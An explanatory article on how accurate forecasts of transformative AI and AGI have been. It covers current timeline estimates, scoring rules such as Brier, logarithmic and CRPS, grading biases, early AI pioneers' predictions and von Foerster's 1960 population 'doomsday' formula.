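# How accurate have forecasts of transformative AI been?

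## What is predicted for around 2030, and what can be checked already?

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Researchers, company leaders, professional forecasters and hobbyists publish them, and many of the best-known ones point to the years around 2030. Most of those dates are still in the future, so nobody can yet say whether the forecasts are right. But we can already look at the same people's earlier predictions, their forecasts of nearer events, and how long-range forecasts in other fields turned out.

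### What the forecasts are about

Forecasters use several terms that mean different things. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects on the world, whatever kind of system causes them. Forecasters sometimes define it numerically, as AI that leads to a year in which world economic output exceeds its earlier peak by 15%. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though each forecaster sets the exact threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is a stricter term used in surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It requires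 unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The *singularity* is a predicted point after which technological change becomes too fast to foresee, usually because machines improve themselves.

The wording of a survey question can shift a forecast by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, still the most recent of its size in early 2026, the median answer was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Much of this 69-year gap seems to come from phrasing. The HLMI question is about tasks and the other is about occupations, but a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That seems wrong, because Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors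 on the Future of AI* (2025), told respondents to both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Anyone who quotes "what AI researchers expect" has to choose between the two dates.

A *timeline* is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and it is best stated as a probability for each year. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. In August 2025, its community forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030, with 2.3% for dates after 2200. The *median date*, by which the community thought arrival as likely as not, was therefore in April 2027, but the forecast also gave a 25% chance that the system would not have arrived by June 2030.

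A median forecast can also move later simply because time passes without the event. January 2026 went by without such a system. A forecaster who learned nothing else would remove the 25% probability assigned to dates up to then and rescale the remaining 75%. The new median would fall where the old cumulative probability reached 0.25 + 0.75/2, or 62.5%. If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 was spread evenly, that point is in November 2028. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' own list of questions showed August 2028. The forecasters had learned other things by then, but a sixteen-month shift doesn't by itself show that anyone became more sceptical.

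A forecast doesn't fail just because its median date passes, since about half of a good forecaster's median dates should pass before the predicted event happens. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an earlier community median of January 2026 for the same question, and that month passed without the predicted event.

### The dates as they stand in late 2026

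Five methods produce most of the dates. Surveys collect many AI researchers' answers to the same question and report the median. Tournaments and standing panels collect probabilities from selected forecasters, with fixed criteria for *resolution* (the ruling on whether the event has happened), and compare them with events as they come due. Metaculus works similarly but uses volunteers. Trend models extend a measured quantity until it reaches a level that the modeller equates with AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes versions based on AI companies' revenue, computing power matched to the human brain, and measured capabilities. Scenarios describe one course of events in detail. In individual judgement, a person weighs what they know and names a date.

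Readers can easily mistake a scenario's date for a median forecast. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later wrote that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Individuals who give forecasts may also have aims besides accuracy. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

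The newest major forecast also gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* will likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their researcher forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down substantially, as Lifland and colleagues urge them to, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong.

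The Forecasting Research Institute got a much later date when it surveyed a panel of experts and *superforecasters* (generalists chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) in April and May 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median was 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals in the top 10% at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The institute's own summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), makes that median conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panelist gave an 80% chance that there would be general agreement by 2100 that AGI exists, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% (50% × 80%) than 50%.

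Three other dates that come up often are a company goal and two predictions by one person, not medians. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described an automated AI researcher by March 2028 as an internal goal and said the company might fail at it completely. OpenAI still held to the target in September 2026. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test (conversing so well that judges take it for a human) in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He repeated both predictions in 2024.

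| Forecaster | Event | Date | Conditions and kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Range across the authors; presumably the same assumption | Lifland and colleagues |
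| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of tests at the level of a typical graduate | August 2028 | Community median; someone must test the system and announce it | Metaculus' list of questions |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": harder tests, including a two-hour Turing test | October 2032 | Community median; same requirement | Metaculus' list of questions |
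| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats top-tenth professionals at 90% of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) | Median, given arrival before 2100 | Lee; the institute's June 2026 summary |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | Median; no major disruption to science | Sarma and colleagues; Grace and colleagues |
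| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Full automation of labour: the same for every occupation | 2116 | Median; no major disruption to science | Sarma and colleagues; Grace and colleagues |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company goal, no probability | HotNews.ro |
| Ray Kurzweil, since 2005 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Single date, no probability | *The Singularity Is Near* |
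| Ray Kurzweil, since 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Single date, no probability | *The Singularity Is Near* |

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. The forecasts on the two Metaculus questions are four years apart. Under both questions, a system counts only once someone has devised, tested and publicly announced it, so a capable system that nobody tests doesn't count. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder question's criteria, which include a two-hour Turing test in which judges instructed to expose the machine can send it text, images and audio.

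But differing definitions can't explain the gap between the forecasts at the top of the table and those in the middle. The AI Futures authors give roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027, which is, if anything, a higher bar than the one the Forecasting Research Institute set. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisations often disagree widely about timelines.

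Timing explains part of the difference, because AI Futures had evidence in November that the panel lacked in May. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 5 November that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI. It is hard for outsiders to judge how reliable this estimate is. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. OpenAI published richer data soon afterwards and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows the field closely on his blog thezvi, agreed with the direction in which AI Futures had changed its forecast, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

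### What can be checked now

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen (events given a 70% chance should happen 70% of the time). The field also lacks independent validation of its most influential models. They are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, which they treat as agreement between independent methods. But it's doubtful how independent the methods are, because forecasters read each other's work, and a single METR report led all the AI Futures authors to change their forecasts at once. Agreement is also no substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes, and the outcomes so far give only indirect evidence about the predictions for 2030.

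AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent public claims, had settled five predictions by September 2026. It judged one correct, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion after comparing forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred, and mostly only company leaders had expected faster progress, by a small margin. What the leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

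These two results conflict less than they appear to. The Ledger's editors choose the most prominent predictions, which favours bold ones, and grade each as a hit or a miss. Todd measures how late the predicted events were. A claim that comes true a year after its date is a miss on the Ledger but a fairly good forecast by Todd's standard. A forecasting record can therefore look too fast or too slow depending on how the claims were chosen and graded.

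When a forecast date passes without the predicted event, that is also weaker evidence about the forecaster than people tend to think. The Metaculus community had given a 25% chance of weakly general AI by January 2026, and it did not arrive by then. If a more doubtful forecaster had said 5%, they would have given this outcome a 95% chance, compared with the community's 75%. That favours the doubter by about 1.27 to 1, which is too weak to justify dismissing the community's view of 2030.

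In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knows of. As of December 2026, the forecast period has not ended.

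Resolved milestones are smaller events with fixed dates, such as a benchmark score (a result on a set of standard tasks) or a product release. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts about ten of these each autumn and grades the predictions a year later. According to Lee, the report graded its predictions for the year to October 2026 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. The same edition ends its new list with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define AGI, so there is no stated criterion for grading that prediction next year.

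Reaching the predicted milestones may not have the effects forecasters assume. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that AI's performance on real research work at OpenAI improved far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolated benchmark trends would imply. If he is right, a forecaster could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be wrong by years about AI's economic effects. However, he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI and is where METR found the acceleration.

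A third thing to check is the models' inputs. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws (the regular improvement of AI systems with size and data) have real predictive value. But a forecast can be wrong even when its inputs are right. The AI Futures Project started with revenue of about $20 billion at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and extended the trend to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is a 5,000-fold rise in six years, to near the size of today's world economy. Anyone can check the growth rate each year, but this doesn't show whether growth will continue until revenue reaches $100 trillion, or what level of revenue would amount to AGI. The project concedes that the second point is unclear.

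One check has already gone against the AI Futures authors' own model. Less than three months before their November update, the model's most aggressive version implied a chance below 4% that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by that month. They now read METR's report as showing a 1.7-fold speedup. If METR's estimate holds up, the model underestimated a quantity central to it. The authors responded by moving their dates earlier, but such a large surprise could equally be a reason to trust the model less, whether it points to earlier or later dates.

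Climate, energy, population and geopolitical forecasts, unlike AI forecasts, can be checked against decades of outcomes. They can show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, and whether forecasters generally expect change too early or too late. It is uncertain whether any of this applies to AI, since skill at one kind of question often fails to transfer even to a similar kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions about coming events, but that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested systems from about a year earlier on conditional questions (if this party wins, what happens to the stock market?), they did significantly worse. Humans seem to have a similar problem. Superforecasters earned their name mostly on geopolitics, and in Todd's comparison they underestimated recent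 AI progress more than the AI experts did.

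## How is a forecast of AI progress scored?

Most probability forecasts are accurate to some degree rather than simply right or wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 2%, both did badly, but the second did worse. A *scoring rule* expresses that difference as a number. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the most common scoring rules for yes-or-no events. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the mathematics of scoring rules.

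### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - y)^2$$

The *logarithmic score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln p \ \text{ if it happened}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it did not}$$

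In both cases, a lower score is better. Suppose Ann gave an AI system a 2% chance of winning a certain competition by a certain date, and Ben gave it a 10% chance.

| Forecast | Brier, system wins | Brier, no win | Log, system wins | Log, no win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| Ben, 10% | 0.8100 | 0.0100 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

If a system wins, Ben scores better under both rules. Ann's Brier score is only about a fifth worse than his, but their logarithmic scores differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because Ben thought the event five times as likely. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot for events that most forecasters thought improbable, including several recent AI milestones.

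Ben's better score on one event doesn't show that he is the better forecaster. If the two gave the same probabilities to 100 similar events and four of them happened, Ann would have the better average under both rules. Ben would have the better average only if more than about 5% of the events happened (logarithmic score) or more than 6% (Brier score).

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they really believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper, such as one in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* that awards the probability placed on the actual result. Under that rule, someone predicting whether a die will show a six would average 0.80 by saying 5%, but only 0.72 by giving the honest answer of 17%. The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if right and loses 2.3 if wrong.

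### Calibration, hit rates and baselines

Calibration is necessary for a good record but doesn't guarantee a useful one. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. One forecaster knew only the overall spread of product lifetimes, and two others also knew part of what determined each product's lifetime. All three gave the right probabilities given what they knew, so they were perfectly calibrated. But the least informed had an average logarithmic score of 2.28 and the best informed 0.99, where lower is better.

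Forecasters can also be badly calibrated without leaning towards fast or slow progress. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an early check of Metaculus's AI questions, Charles Dillon looked at 16 that asked for a number. Eight resolved towards faster or less safe progress than the community had predicted, and eight resolved the other way. But only two fell inside the range to which the community had given a 50% chance, when about eight should have, so the forecasters were far too confident in both directions.

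The hit rate, the share of predictions that came true, is the most popular measure and the easiest to misread. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research body CAWCR, reports that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Yet Finley's forecasts had some skill, since a tornado came in 28% of the cases where he forecast one and in under 1% of the cases where he didn't. Neither fact can be seen from his hit rate, because almost all of his correct forecasts were for no tornado.

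Forecasters can also raise their hit rate on AI by making many safe predictions, such as "AI models will score higher on tests next year". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that a perfect record of predicting sunrise impresses nobody. We can only compare forecasters on the same questions, or against a *baseline forecast*, which follows a mechanical rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

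Whether a forecaster looks skilled can depend on the baseline. Dillon found that the Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.203 on 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. That beats the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But only 11 of the 41 developments happened in time, and always saying 27% would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community. This baseline is somewhat unfair, because nobody knew the 27% in advance, but it shows that the community's score is weak evidence of skill. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy, found that about 70% of Metaculus' numerical AI forecasts beat a flat distribution, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. Like the 50% baseline, a flat distribution is easy to beat, so beating an extrapolated trend would be better evidence of skill.

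### Scoring a date

Most forecasts of AGI name a date. To score one fully, a reviewer needs the forecaster's probability of arrival by every date, $F(s)$. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) treats such a forecast as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("has it arrived yet?") and adds up the Brier scores:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,t) = \int \left(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}\right)^2 ds$$

Here $t$ is the actual date of arrival, and the term $\mathbf{1}\{s \ge t\}$ is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The two invented forecasts below have the same median, the end of 2030.

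| Probability of arrival by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow forecast | 0% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Wide forecast | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |

If we check once a year and the system arrives during 2030, the narrow forecast scores 0.34 and the wide one 0.83. If the system hasn't arrived by the end of 2033, the narrow forecast has accumulated a score of 2.84 and the wide one 2.03.

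A reviewer who knows only the median can't tell these two forecasts apart. Scoring the median as a 50% forecast that AGI arrives by that date doesn't help, because the score is 0.25 whether AGI arrives by then, $(0.5-1)^2$, or not, $(0.5-0)^2$. The reviewer can still measure how many years the median was off, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that this absolute error is a suitable penalty for a median. But for a single event like AGI, that error gives no credit to the forecaster who admitted to being unsure.

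With a full distribution, a reviewer can also start scoring before the event happens. Taggart and colleagues show that the CRPS stays proper if the reviewer counts only the dates up to a cut-off fixed in advance. If the system hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the narrow forecast has a score of 0.0025 so far and the wide one 0.13. The logarithmic version uses the probability of *no* arrival by the cut-off, which is 95% for the narrow forecast and 70% for the wide one, giving scores of 0.05 and 0.36. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this score is proper too. Forecasts for the 2030s can therefore be partly scored now, if the forecasters published probabilities for the years that have passed.

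### Vague words and untestable events

Many well-known AI predictions include neither a probability nor a clear event. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a workshop exercise in which participants' interpretations of "a fair chance" ranged from 15% to 75%. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of "a fair chance" gets a Brier score of 0.02 when read as 15% and 0.56 when read as 75%.

The event can be just as unclear. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) compares two researchers who answered a question about when machines would be roughly as good as humans. Pei Wang took the question to be about AI that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do. Nils Nilsson rephrased it as the date when AI could do around 80% of human jobs. Either event could happen decades before the other. People who predict a year may also mean either that AI is more likely than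 not to arrive by then or that it is almost certain to.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing expert forecasts, recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. The economist Tim Harford discussed this method in the Financial Times in September 2026, in response to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Harford observes that the method is not a wholly satisfactory way to test such a forecast.

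People can score forecasts of human extinction only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01, and one who gave it a 0% chance gets a perfect score of 0. The forecaster who gave the lowest probability will always score best, whatever the true risk was, so a good score on extinction questions is not evidence of good judgement.

Tetlock is part of a project that tries to get round this, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The small losses are observable, so reviewers can score those forecasts. According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. It is unclear whether forecasters who are accurate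 about billion-pound losses would also be accurate about billion-death losses, since the two could have quite different causes.

Conditional forecasts are also harder to test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2030 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Only one of those conditions can come true, so no one will be able to score the other forecast.

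### Graders, famous predictions and moving targets

People who grade their own predictions have an interest in the result, and they also decide what to publish. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes even though his methods didn't work especially well. Even honest graders can score the same predictions very differently. The *State of AI Report*'s latest grades give it a success rate of 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as hits. Ray Kurzweil and his outside graders have reached very different totals for the same list of predictions. Some reviewers avoid the hit-or-miss choice by calculating a *pace multiplier*, which is actual progress divided by predicted progress.

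Even an impartial grader may be working from a skewed list of forecasts. AI Impacts thinks that people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI experts, and that short-range predictions are more likely to get recorded. It guesses that the first effect makes median predictions around two decades earlier, and that voluntary public statements run less than a decade earlier than survey answers. If that's roughly right, a collection of famous quotations would make forecasts look too early even if AI researchers as a whole had no bias. Editors who pick the most striking failures make this worse.

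Resolution can go wrong even when the question looks precise. Metaculus had a question on whether the US government would ban TikTok or force a sale before 2025. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) lists this among events that had occurred by August 2024, presumably because of an April 2024 law, but the law's ban wasn't due to start until January 2025. A forecaster who took "ban" to mean a ban in effect would have lost points despite understanding the situation correctly. Other questions stay unresolved long after they are due. The person behind many of Metaculus' AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but he still hadn't done so 18 months later.

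Forecasts about benchmarks also depend on people continuing to use and maintain the benchmark. Dillon mentions a question about how many machines would reach a certain speed on Graph500, a test for supercomputers. Forecasters had to predict both the hardware and whether its owners would run the test. On other questions, scores barely rose because apparently nobody had tried, or a system met the technical requirements but its makers hadn't submitted the result to a journal. These results look like slow progress, but the cause was lack of interest. If a benchmark's maintainers correct its problems or change its scoring after the forecast, the new score no longer measures what the forecaster was asked to predict. The fairest fix is to run the original version as well, if that is still possible.

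### Why early arrivals and missed deadlines both mislead

Suppose forecasters give each of ten AI milestones a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and suppose they are exactly right. Each milestone has the same chance of arriving in every year that it remains outstanding. The chance that a given milestone has arrived after $t$ years is then

$$1 - 0.5^{\,t/10}$$

After three years, each event has an 18.8% chance of having happened, so on average about 1.9 of the ten have. Those events came about eight and a half years before their median dates, on average. A reviewer who looks only at them will conclude that the forecast dates were much too late, even though all ten forecasts gave the correct probabilities.

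The remedy is to compare the number of milestones reached by that date with the number the forecasts implied. If the forecasts implied 1.9, reaching two is unremarkable. If the milestones are independent, five or more would be reached by then only about 2.5% of the time, so that would be good evidence that the forecasts were too slow. None would be reached one time in eight, so three years without a milestone would prove very little. In practice, one advance can bring several AI milestones at once, so they aren't independent, and reaching five early is weaker evidence than the 2.5% suggests.

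Lehmann demonstrated the bias with 100,000 simulated events and a forecaster who knew every true probability. Until all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities looked too low. In Metaculus data, 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines still in the future. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points for given forecasts. Lehmann recommends leaving out forecasts whose deadlines haven't passed or, better, collecting probabilities for each year. Leaving those forecasts out removes the bias but also excludes most forecasts about the 2030s.

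Dillon's data show that the correction can reverse the result. Seven of 41 Metaculus questions about the date of some AI development had resolved, six of them earlier than the community predicted, which makes its forecasts look far too late. But the community had given 11 of the 41 developments at least a 25% chance of arriving by the time he checked. Using the bottom of each probability range he reports, it expected at least 5.75 of those 11 to have arrived, and only four had. On these questions, its forecasts look slightly too early. The sample is tiny, though, and commenters thought one more question should have counted as an arrival.

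Lists of missed deadlines have the opposite bias. After the full ten years, an average of five milestones from the ten perfect forecasts will have arrived by their median dates and five will not, as should happen with accurate medians. A reviewer who lists only the misses will find that every forecast on the list predicted its milestone too early.

For a single event such as AGI, the bias lasts until the event happens. Suppose ten people predict dates for it at three-year intervals from 2024 to 2051, and it arrives in 2038. Five of them were too early and five too late. But a reviewer at the end of 2037 would find five failed predictions, all too early, and could not yet fault the other five. Nobody can prove that a forecast of AGI was too late until AGI exists, so every predicted date that has failed so far was too early.

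## What became of the predictions made before 2012, and of Ray Kurzweil's?

Until AGI exists, every predicted AGI date that has passed must have been too early, so we learn little by counting the failed predictions from before 2012. We can learn more from how far off they were, what the forecasters based them on, and how the same people did on smaller predictions that could have erred in either direction.

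### The founders' deadlines

Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the originals of many early predictions for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most of the predictions people still quote come from Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, and I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote theirs a generation later.

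| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Within ten years a computer will "be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | Happened in 1997 |
| Simon, 1960 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Not met |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that improve themselves set off an explosion in science; his guess is 1978 | 1978 | Not met |
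| Good, 1965 | It is "more probable than not" that someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine" "within the twentieth century" | End of 2000 | Not met |
| Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" | Roughly 1992–97 | Not met |
| Good, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10" | 2004 | Not met |
| Moravec, 1988 | Brain-level computing power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | 2010 and 2030 | Both met, if graphics chips count |
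| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" (superhuman intelligence) | 2030 | Open |

People often cite Simon's 1960 sentence from his 1965 book, which would move the deadline to 1985. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage says people will keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. That is a fair point about employment, but people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines could do all of them, and Simon stated the technical claim without qualification. Machines in 1985 couldn't do most human work at any price. Simon's chess prediction is easier to score, and it took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

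Good was more careful than the others. In 1959 he guessed 20 years for a really useful artificial brain, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. He also allowed that it might take over a century. His 1965 forecast claimed only better than even odds, so its failure alone is weak evidence against him. His forecasts look worse together, because between 1962 and 1970 his central date moved back 16 years, from 1978 to 1994.

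Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a report for Life magazine, quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also described watching the robot roll down a corridor and push a block off a platform, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said the team had never demonstrated anything for Darrach, because they were changing computers at the time.

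Minsky later claimed that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who put the wait at between four and four hundred years. The earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found dates from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was. A list of failed predictions should include the 1967 quotation, which Minsky did write, but not the 1970 one.

Some of AI's founders believed that solving chess would reveal the core of human intellect, and that scientists would work out how people think within a few years. Computers eventually won at chess, but with methods that didn't solve most other problems. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized the AI methods of the time in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser, who hadn't expected much from the report,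 found its criticisms largely correct and notes that AI researchers hardly responded to them.

These optimists don't represent the whole field, because the vast majority of early AI publications gave no timetable, and researchers who doubted that progress would be fast had less reason to write about it. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that the period in which people and computers would need to think together might last ten years or 500. Some doubters were badly wrong too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers can't have it. Millions of people now use machine translation, but Taube's error doesn't appear on lists of missed deadlines because he gave no date.

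After the early 1970s, researchers mostly stopped publishing dates. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, two of them Moravec's. All three extended the trend in computing power until it matched an estimate of the human brain's. Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* (1988) was ten trillion operations per second. He was right about the hardware, since supercomputers passed that level more than two decades ago, but they did not become intelligent. His forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years could still come true, since it runs until 2038.

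Besides the forecast in the table, Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that humanity would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. His wider window, from 2005 to 2030, has four years left. A 25-year window isn't precise, but the forecast could have been wrong if superhuman intelligence had arrived before 2005, which it did not, and will be wrong if it hasn't arrived by the end of the window.

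### A singularity dated to the day

The most exact singularity prediction was about human population rather than machines. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in Science. They calculated that world population would become infinite on that date, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

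Ordinary exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. Von Foerster's team suggested that people are different from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping itself alive and grows faster. They wrote this as

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0 N^{\,1+1/k}$$

where $N$ is the population and $a_0$ and $k$ are constants. They then fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

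$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

With $k$ at 0.99, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population, so doubling the population doubles the rate. Each doubling then takes about half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. The exact day, 13 November, was presumably a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way.

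The table compares the formula with the real population. The last column gives the growth rate needed to follow the formula.

| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −7% | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | −12% | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −7% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | +56% | 5.9% |
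| November 2022 | 45 | 8.0 | +470% | 25% |

The formula did well for three decades. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern notes that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts for a time, including in the 1970s and 1980s. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the prediction for years, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science in 1987.

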